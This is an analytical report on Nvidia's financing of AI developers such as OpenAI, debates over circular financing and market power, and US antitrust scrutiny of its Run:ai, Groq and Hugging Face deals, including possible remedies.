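An investment also affects Nvidia's accounts and incentives differently than a discount would. If Nvidia cut the price of the chips from $30 billion to $20 billion, it would report $20 billion in revenue. If it instead buys $10 billion of fairly priced shares, it reports $30 billion in revenue and owns the shares. Other customers also don't see a lower price that they could ask for. As a shareholder, Nvidia profits if OpenAI becomes more valuable, so it has a reason to want OpenAI to beat the other AI developers that buy its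 chips.

The Ohio guarantee is harder to price because it may never cost Nvidia anything. If it lowered the interest rate on $105 billion of borrowing by two percentage points, the project would save $2.1 billion a year. A chipmaker without Nvidia's credit rating could not offer the same saving, but some suppliers can. Hoffman notes that Broadcom did much the same for Anthropic a few weeks earlier.

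### Is Nvidia inflating demand?

The complaint that Nvidia feeds a bubble is mainly about investors and lenders. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here". If a company pays its customers to buy its products, its sales overstate the demand for those products.

Nvidia rejects the charge. It says the Ohio deal is not circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. In remarks quoted by Parekh, Huang called the idea "ridiculous" and said Nvidia's investments are a small percentage of what the AI developers must raise.

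He is right about the size of the OpenAI investment. Nvidia values the equipment OpenAI could take through 2030, including an extension of the Ohio site, at roughly $600 billion. Its $30 billion investment is 5% of that, and less than its data centre business's average monthly revenue in the latest quarter. Nvidia has committed more than that to other companies. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates corporate power, cites a Financial Times estimate from May 2026 that Nvidia had committed about $90 billion to investments and partnerships in 16 months. But even $90 billion could account for only a modest part of Nvidia's sales over such a period.

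Some of Nvidia's critics worry more about debt. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management told Tully that Nvidia was enabling weaker customers to borrow. CoreWeave, for instance, had agreed to supply OpenAI with $22.4 billion of computing capacity and was paying more than 8% on some of the loans financing it. If customers like these failed, their lenders could seize the GPUs and resell them. Nvidia would then have to compete with its own used chips just as orders for new ones were falling.

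Tully distinguishes this from the lending that brought down the telecoms suppliers Nortel and Lucent around 2000, when struggling network companies borrowed from them to buy equipment that piled up unused. Ordinary vendor financing, such as a carmaker's loan to a driver, works well if the buyer wants the product and can pay for it. The important questions for AI are whether the chips are in use and whether anyone outside the circle is paying for the results.

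The answer to both has been yes in 2026. In March, Huang described shortages of almost everything, whereas Nortel's customers had stockpiled equipment. Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to AI to ROI (2026). OpenAI had taken in $4.3 billion and lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Ben Thompson of Stratechery stopped believing in a bubble because AI agents were using so much more computing power and attracting new kinds of users.

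These figures suggest that the Ponzi comparison is wrong and that the "little revenue" in the podcast summary is badly out of date. They are weaker evidence about whether companies are building too much, because a surge in demand can end within a year and the Ohio lease runs for 20. A forecast that Tully cited in 2025 put OpenAI's operating loss at $74 billion in 2028, the year its first Ohio buildings are due to open. OpenAI's prospects may have improved since, but Nvidia will start guaranteeing the site at about the time OpenAI is under the greatest financial strain.

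### Does the money pick winners?

The other complaint is that Nvidia's money favours some AI developers over others and keeps rival chipmakers out, which would matter even if every chip were in constant use. Antitrust scholars have warned that a stake in OpenAI could tempt Nvidia to offer worse terms to OpenAI's competitors, and Nvidia's control over who gets scarce chips would let it do so.

Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that every customer would remain a top priority whether or not Nvidia owned part of it. In explaining the Ohio deal, Nvidia also said that the largest cloud companies can secure their own land and power, while AI developers are growing faster than their credit. This is a reasonable defence of supporting AI developers as a group, but it doesn't explain how Nvidia chooses among them.

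SOMO counted 283 funding rounds in 241 companies that involved Nvidia between 2021 and 2025. About 250 of them involved only shares. Nvidia had invested in nine of the ten most heavily funded startups on Forbes's 2026 list of promising AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It had backed Cohere and the search company Perplexity four times each.

SOMO takes this as evidence that Nvidia is steering the industry, particularly towards kinds of AI that need a lot of chips. The count can't establish that, because Nvidia may be joining rounds that other investors were already eager to fund, in which case the startups would have been well funded anyway. A supplier trying to make one company win would also be unlikely to back so many competitors. Nvidia took part in a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI, for example, within weeks of its letter to OpenAI. A news report quoted by Noahpinion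 put Nvidia's planned share at up to $2 billion and said the financing was tied to Nvidia's chips.

The spread of Nvidia's investments is less reassuring for a startup that Nvidia has turned down. If most of the startup's competitors have Nvidia's money and endorsement, investors and cloud companies may be more cautious about working with it. Nobody has published evidence that such startups also wait longer for chips.

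The evidence that Nvidia shuts out rival chipmakers is stronger, because a contract requires the Ohio site to host only Nvidia's equipment. OpenAI can still buy from AMD and design its own chips, as it is doing, but it can't install them there. Nvidia expects the site to go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. If OpenAI replaced the machines every five years, four generations would bring Nvidia $600 billion to $800 billion, based on its own estimate. A rival with a better chip in 2033 could not compete for that business, however low its price.

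How much this matters depends on how many good sites are left. Nvidia says it is securing land and power because they are a critical constraint, which also gives competitors reason to worry. But Nvidia says most of its customers will continue to find their own sites, and 4.25 gigawatts is less than the 6 gigawatts AMD is due to supply to OpenAI elsewhere. One exclusive campus leaves plenty of room for other chips, though a dozen might not.

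### Who can still reach the frontier?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed well and had reportedly cost very little to train, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than 16% in a day. Stoller wrote, in passages quoted in META-SPIEL's *DeepSeek and the Satellite of Love*, that big American companies try to win through "monopolization and extractive techniques" instead of better products, and he compared the technology industry to Boeing. He found DeepSeek's work impressive and said that a cheaper and better product from a Chinese firm made America feel "quite… Soviet".

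Stoller argued that companies protected from competition grow careless, and that DeepSeek, an outsider with less money, had shown it. DeepSeek is good evidence that money alone does not decide who makes progress. But it trained its model on about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research. Nvidia's sales have multiplied since the day its shares fell, and the leading American developers have kept improving their models quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Boeing.

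Other AI developers have still stayed close to the leaders. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. A startup can build a product on either without raising $50 billion for a gigawatt of its own computing capacity. It would still need chips to run the model, and customers who pay for the most capable system may not want one that is three months behind.

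The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes would be wasteful. Training a frontier model has some of the same economics, because the developer pays a huge cost once and can spread it over any number of users. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete at the frontier, with Chinese companies close behind, and none has pulled far enough ahead to drive out the others.

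An industry can have room for several companies and still be very hard to enter. A new developer that wants to train at the largest scale needs either a profitable business to pay for it, like Google's, or a supplier willing to back the developer with its own credit. Nvidia is one such supplier, but Amazon and Broadcom have also shown they will pay to win a large customer. OpenAI and Anthropic can make these suppliers compete for their business. A developer with a good idea but no revenue has fewer offers, so Nvidia's decision to invest may matter much more to it than it ever did to OpenAI.

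## What have antitrust enforcers done about Nvidia since 2024?

The US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia in 2024 and had not sued it by early December 2026. In the meantime, Nvidia bought two software companies, paid $20 billion for a rival's technology and many of its staff, and agreed to buy Hugging Face, a widely used library of open AI models. Investigators have asked about all four deals.

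### The 2024 inquiries

The Justice Department and the FTC agree on which agency will handle a company. In early June 2024, The New York Times and Politico reported that the Justice Department would lead on Nvidia while the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. Such an agreement lets officials start an investigation but doesn't indicate whether the company broke the law.

On 30 July, the Demand Progress Education Fund and nine other advocacy groups wrote to Jonathan Kanter, then head of the department's antitrust division, to support an investigation. They accused Nvidia of using contracts to stop customers from dealing with competitors. Their evidence was an article about the GeForce Partner Program, a 2018 marketing scheme for gaming graphics cards that Nvidia dropped within months. That program is weak evidence of how Nvidia sells data centre chips.

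The Open Markets Institute signed the letter, but Stoller's organization, the American Economic Liberties Project, did not. Stoller does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter or on any of the 2024 inquiries, and his view can't be inferred from his allies' support.

Two days later, The Information reported that officials were looking into complaints about Nvidia's sales practices and had contacted several of its competitors. Nvidia replied that it obeyed all laws and would gladly give regulators any information they needed, according to Fortune's *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices* (2024). Around the same time, Politico reported that the department was also examining Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides a cluster of GPUs among many jobs so that fewer sit idle. Customers who use their GPUs more fully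 need fewer of them, so Nvidia could have had a reason to restrict the software.

On 3 September, King and Nylen (2024) reported in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* that the department had moved from questionnaires to legally binding demands for information, sent to Nvidia and other companies. Nvidia declined to comment at first, but said the next day that it had checked with the department and had received no subpoena. The dispute may have been partly about wording, because antitrust officials often use a "civil investigative demand", which reporters commonly call a subpoena.

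Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the investigation in a letter to Kanter that her office released on 5 September. She argued that Nvidia's dominance was scaring off investors, and cited a fall of about 80% in the number of US venture deals for AI chip companies between 2022 and 2023. That figure comes from a September 2023 article, so it cannot cover all of 2023, and higher interest rates had cut investment in most kinds of startup by then.

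The Run:ai inquiry ended without a lawsuit. The European Commission cleared the purchase in December 2024. The Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data centre GPUs, but found that customers would still have other software for managing them. Nvidia closed the deal days later and said it would make Run:ai's software open source.

The wider investigation continued under President Trump, who said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia until he learned how hard it would be for anyone to catch up with it. China's market regulator went further in September 2025. It announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is hard to tell whether China was enforcing its antitrust law or seeking leverage in the talks.

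### The Groq deal and the loss of an antitrust chief

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia announced a *license-and-hire deal* with Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference (running a finished AI model). In such a deal, a company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup. Nvidia paid $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's September valuation. Groq's chief executive, president and many other employees moved to Nvidia.

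The legal form matters because it can affect whether a deal must be reported for merger review. Companies planning a large merger must notify both federal agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The rule also covers purchases of shares and assets. Officials have long treated an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, but not a non-exclusive one like Nvidia's, because the owner can still license the technology to others.

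Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal disputed that distinction in a letter to Huang, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released on 19 March. They argued that the right to license Groq's technology is worth much less to anyone else now that the people who would improve it work for Nvidia. They also cited a federal rule that requires officials to ignore any device for avoiding notification and look at the substance of the deal. They asked Huang to say by 3 April whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to escape scrutiny. The structure can save a buyer time, but the agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report.

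The senators' best evidence of harm concerns OpenAI. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some inference work and that the talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI then agreed to take 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. But OpenAI still had other choices, and in January 2026 it signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, another maker of inference chips.

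Within three months, Nvidia announced a processor that used Groq's design, so it did not shelve the technology. Customers may therefore get Groq's ideas sooner and in larger volumes than Groq could have supplied, but they will get them from Nvidia, the company Groq might have helped them avoid buying from.

Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden had already written on 4 February to the heads of both antitrust agencies about license-and-hire deals. One recipient was Gail Slater, who had succeeded Kanter in March 2025. She was out of office eight days after the letter, having lost a series of disputes with senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, according to Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026).

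On the day Slater left, Stoller wrote that he had "not been a fan" but that things "could get worse now", according to Common Dreams. In *Big Business Has Pam Bondi Fire Trump's Antitrust Chief* (2026), he credits Slater with a promising start, but says she achieved little and played internal politics badly. He alleges that the deeper cause of her removal was corruption, and that Attorney General Pam Bondi and her deputy had spent months overruling Slater, often at the request of a corporate lobbyist. He calls her removal "the final victory of corporate power" within Trump's coalition. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Calls For Congressional Investigation of Corruption at Bondi DOJ*, he describes the administration's antitrust policy as a "pay-to-play scheme".

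His examples are the ticketing company Live Nation and mergers in other industries, not Nvidia. If he is right, a company with Nvidia's access to the White House has little to fear from antitrust enforcers, though the Nvidia investigation did not end when Slater left.

### Hugging Face and the wider investigation

The department was asking about the Groq licence by September 2026, according to the Taiwanese business report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Reuters published a much fuller account on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese summary of the Reuters account, lists questions about Run:ai, Groq and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. Officials also asked whether Nvidia had offered customers larger allocations of its chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

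That last question is central to a possible tying case. Inference is where Nvidia's rivals have the best chance of competing. If Nvidia made access to scarce GPUs conditional on buying its inference processors, a rival with a better inference chip could lose the sale because it had no GPUs to offer. As with the earlier allegations, nobody has published a contract or a salesperson's message showing that this happened.

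On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million developers as users. Nvidia would pay shareholders $11.9 billion and spend up to $1 billion to keep employees. It expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry.

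Developers often get both a model and the code that runs it from Hugging Face. An owner that also sold chips could make sure new models ran well on its own hardware at release and on AMD's three months later. It might also learn before its competitors which models and chips were gaining users. Nvidia promises that the site will keep working with other chip and cloud companies. If Nvidia breaks that promise, developers can copy open models to another site, but getting 18 million people to switch is harder.

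The Hugging Face deal may be easier to challenge than Nvidia's existing business. Under the Clayton Act, the government must show only that a merger may substantially lessen competition, not that Nvidia has already excluded anyone. As of late October, the department had not announced a "second request", the formal demand for documents that extends the waiting period. The agencies seldom announce these requests, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of whether the department has made one.

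Politics makes the outcome harder to predict. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss the inquiry but said that Trump's department would keep prioritizing the development of superintelligence. Trump has owned Nvidia shares and gave Huang a national science award, though there is no sign that he has intervened. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes the broader investigation as years long and still under way.

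Calls for tougher action grew after Huang resigned in November 2026 amid national security investigations and Nvidia reinstated him within weeks. The digital rights group Fight for the Future argued in its *Statement* (2026) that the real scandal was a failure to regulate monopoly, not China. On 3 December, Warren suggested breaking up Nvidia, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big and Too Powerful'* (2026). Her immediate reasons were reports of illegal chip sales to China and questions about Huang. Those fall under export control and national security law, and would do little to prove an antitrust case.

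### What share of which market?

A monopolization case starts by defining a market, because a company's share depends on what the court counts. Nvidia's critics have used at least four figures:

| Nvidia's share | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | GPUs of all kinds, including gaming | Accelerators that are not GPUs |
| 90% | High-end data centre GPUs | Google's and Amazon's own chips |
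| 92% | Graphics cards for PCs, late 2025 | All data centre chips |
| 98% | Data centre GPUs shipped in 2023 | Google's and Amazon's own chips |

The 92% figure, from the senators' March 2026 letter, is Nvidia's share of PC graphics cards and has almost nothing to do with frontier AI. The senators cite it, along with AMD's fall from 12% in early 2024 to 7%, as evidence that competition is shrinking. They do not mention that AMD had gained a point in the latest quarter, while Nvidia had slipped from 94%.

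The chips that cloud companies design for themselves matter much more. Suppose Nvidia sells 98 of every 100 data centre GPUs, and the cloud companies install another 40 accelerators of their own design. Counting these accelerators reduces Nvidia's share from 98% to 70%. When Google used its chips only for its own work, a court could reasonably have left them out of the market. Leaving them out is harder to justify now that customers can rent them and Anthropic has ordered billions of dollars' worth.

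The US courts faced a similar problem in 1945, when the aluminium maker Alcoa had a share of 33%, 64% or 90%, depending on how they treated scrap and the metal Alcoa used itself. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly not enough. He chose the method that gave 90%, and the court ruled against Alcoa.

Economists usually test a market by asking whether a single seller of everything in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If one company sold all data centre GPUs and made 75 cents on each dollar of sales after direct costs, a 5% increase would raise that to 80 cents on the same quantity of chips. It would then break even if it kept about 94% of its sales. If more than about 6% of purchases moved to Google's or Amazon's chips, the increase would lose money and the market should include those chips.

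The test can mislead when the seller is already a monopolist, because it will have raised its price until any further increase would drive customers away. Their willingness to switch may then show only that they are already overpaying. Many economists think the Supreme Court made this mistake in 1956, when it found that DuPont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers could use other wrappings. Enforcers could make the same mistake with Nvidia because its margins are high.

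### Proving power and exclusion

A large market share is only the start of proving monopoly power. The government would also have to show that rivals could not quickly take Nvidia's customers, using evidence about the cost of leaving CUDA and rivals' access to chip manufacturing. The most direct proof would be records of Nvidia raising prices or worsening its terms without losing many orders. Nvidia would answer that its sales have grown enormously, whereas a classic monopolist restricts output to keep prices high. But those sales could still be lower than they would have been with more competition.

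The senators cite Huang's 2024 boast that, when a competitor's chips are free, "it's not cheap enough" as a sign of how hard it is to leave Nvidia. Huang was talking about the total cost of running a data centre, and his argument has some merit. On his own later figures, land, power and the building make up about 29% of the cost of a one-gigawatt centre. Free equipment would therefore be the better buy if it did more than 29% as much work as Nvidia's. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly spend billions on rival chips that did less than that. The boast is therefore an exaggeration, and it could help either side in court.

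Exclusionary conduct would be the hardest part to prove. Under the appeals court's approach in the 2001 Microsoft case, the government must first show that the conduct harmed competition. Nvidia could then offer a legitimate reason for it, such as better performance when its chips and networking equipment work together. The government would have to rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. It would need contracts, internal messages, testimony from customers who could speak under legal protection, and delivery records that could show whether Nvidia punished disloyal buyers.

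The Microsoft ruling helps the government on Groq. The court required proof only that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly by stopping a young threat, not that Netscape would have grown into a real rival to Windows. The government would still have to explain why a licence that leaves Groq legally free to deal with others counts as exclusion.

### Is intervention worth the risk?

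One argument against intervention is that Nvidia invested in CUDA for years while it earned little, and punishing the company because that investment succeeded may make others less willing to take similar risks. This is a strong objection to penalizing Nvidia for building CUDA, but it does not apply to threats to withhold chips, which would exclude rivals without improving any product.

Delay is another problem. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. On that timetable, a case against Nvidia filed in early 2027 would produce a remedy in about 2032, when buyers may be choosing among very different chips. The judge in the Google case refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, partly because generative AI had brought new competition during the case. Supporters of intervention can reply that delay favours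 whoever is already ahead, and that merger cases can move much faster, as the Arm case did.

Both sides cite China. Opponents fear that weakening America's leading chip company would help Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Warren and Blumenthal argue that China is encouraging competition and open standards among its own chipmakers, which may give it better chips. Neither argument has much bearing on the legal question, but both may influence whether an administration brings a case.

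### What would each remedy change?

Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would keep that company independent without changing Nvidia's current business. Undoing the Groq deal would be more complicated because Nvidia has already put Groq's design into a product, and a court could not order engineers to return to Groq. A court could still order Nvidia to license the technology to competitors.

A ban on exclusivity and retaliation would directly address the alleged threats. Microsoft's 2002 settlement, a useful model, barred the company from punishing computer makers that promoted competing software and required it to offer the largest ones uniform licensing terms. A monitor could compare Nvidia's delivery times for loyal customers with those for customers who also buy from AMD. If customers are free to choose, as Nvidia says, the rule would have little effect on the company. Small customers would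 gain the most because they are the least able to resist pressure.

An unbundling order would force Nvidia to sell its chips and networking equipment separately, which would mainly help rival networking companies. The order would also have to cover prices. If a chip cost $40,000 alone and $41,000 with networking equipment worth $5,000, few customers would buy the chip by itself, even though they could.

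The mildest order to open CUDA would remove a term in Nvidia's software licence that restricts translating CUDA's output to run on other companies' chips. A stronger order could require Nvidia to publish technical details or license its libraries to AMD. Either order would reduce the work of switching but not remove it. US courts are reluctant to make even a monopolist share what it has built, so a judge would probably want proof of illegal conduct involving CUDA itself.

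A breakup would change the most, and its effects would depend on how Nvidia was divided. Networking is the easiest part to separate, because much of it came from Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020. An independent CUDA company would have a reason to support AMD's chips, and the remaining chip company would lose control of the software that keeps customers with it. The chip company would still hold most of the GPU market right after the split, and buyers would still compete for the output of the same few factories.

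Stoller does not appear to have endorsed any of these remedies for Nvidia. On the day Slater left, his organization asked Congress to pass a much broader law in 2029, according to MLex's *Economic Liberties calls for investigation of US DOJ following antitrust chief's ouster* (2026). The law would automatically undo every major merger made under the Trump administration and break up companies that had settled monopolization cases. It could undo the Hugging Face purchase if that deal goes through. It might not cover the Groq deal, which was not formally a merger, and it would not break up the rest of Nvidia unless the government first brought and settled a monopolization case against the company.
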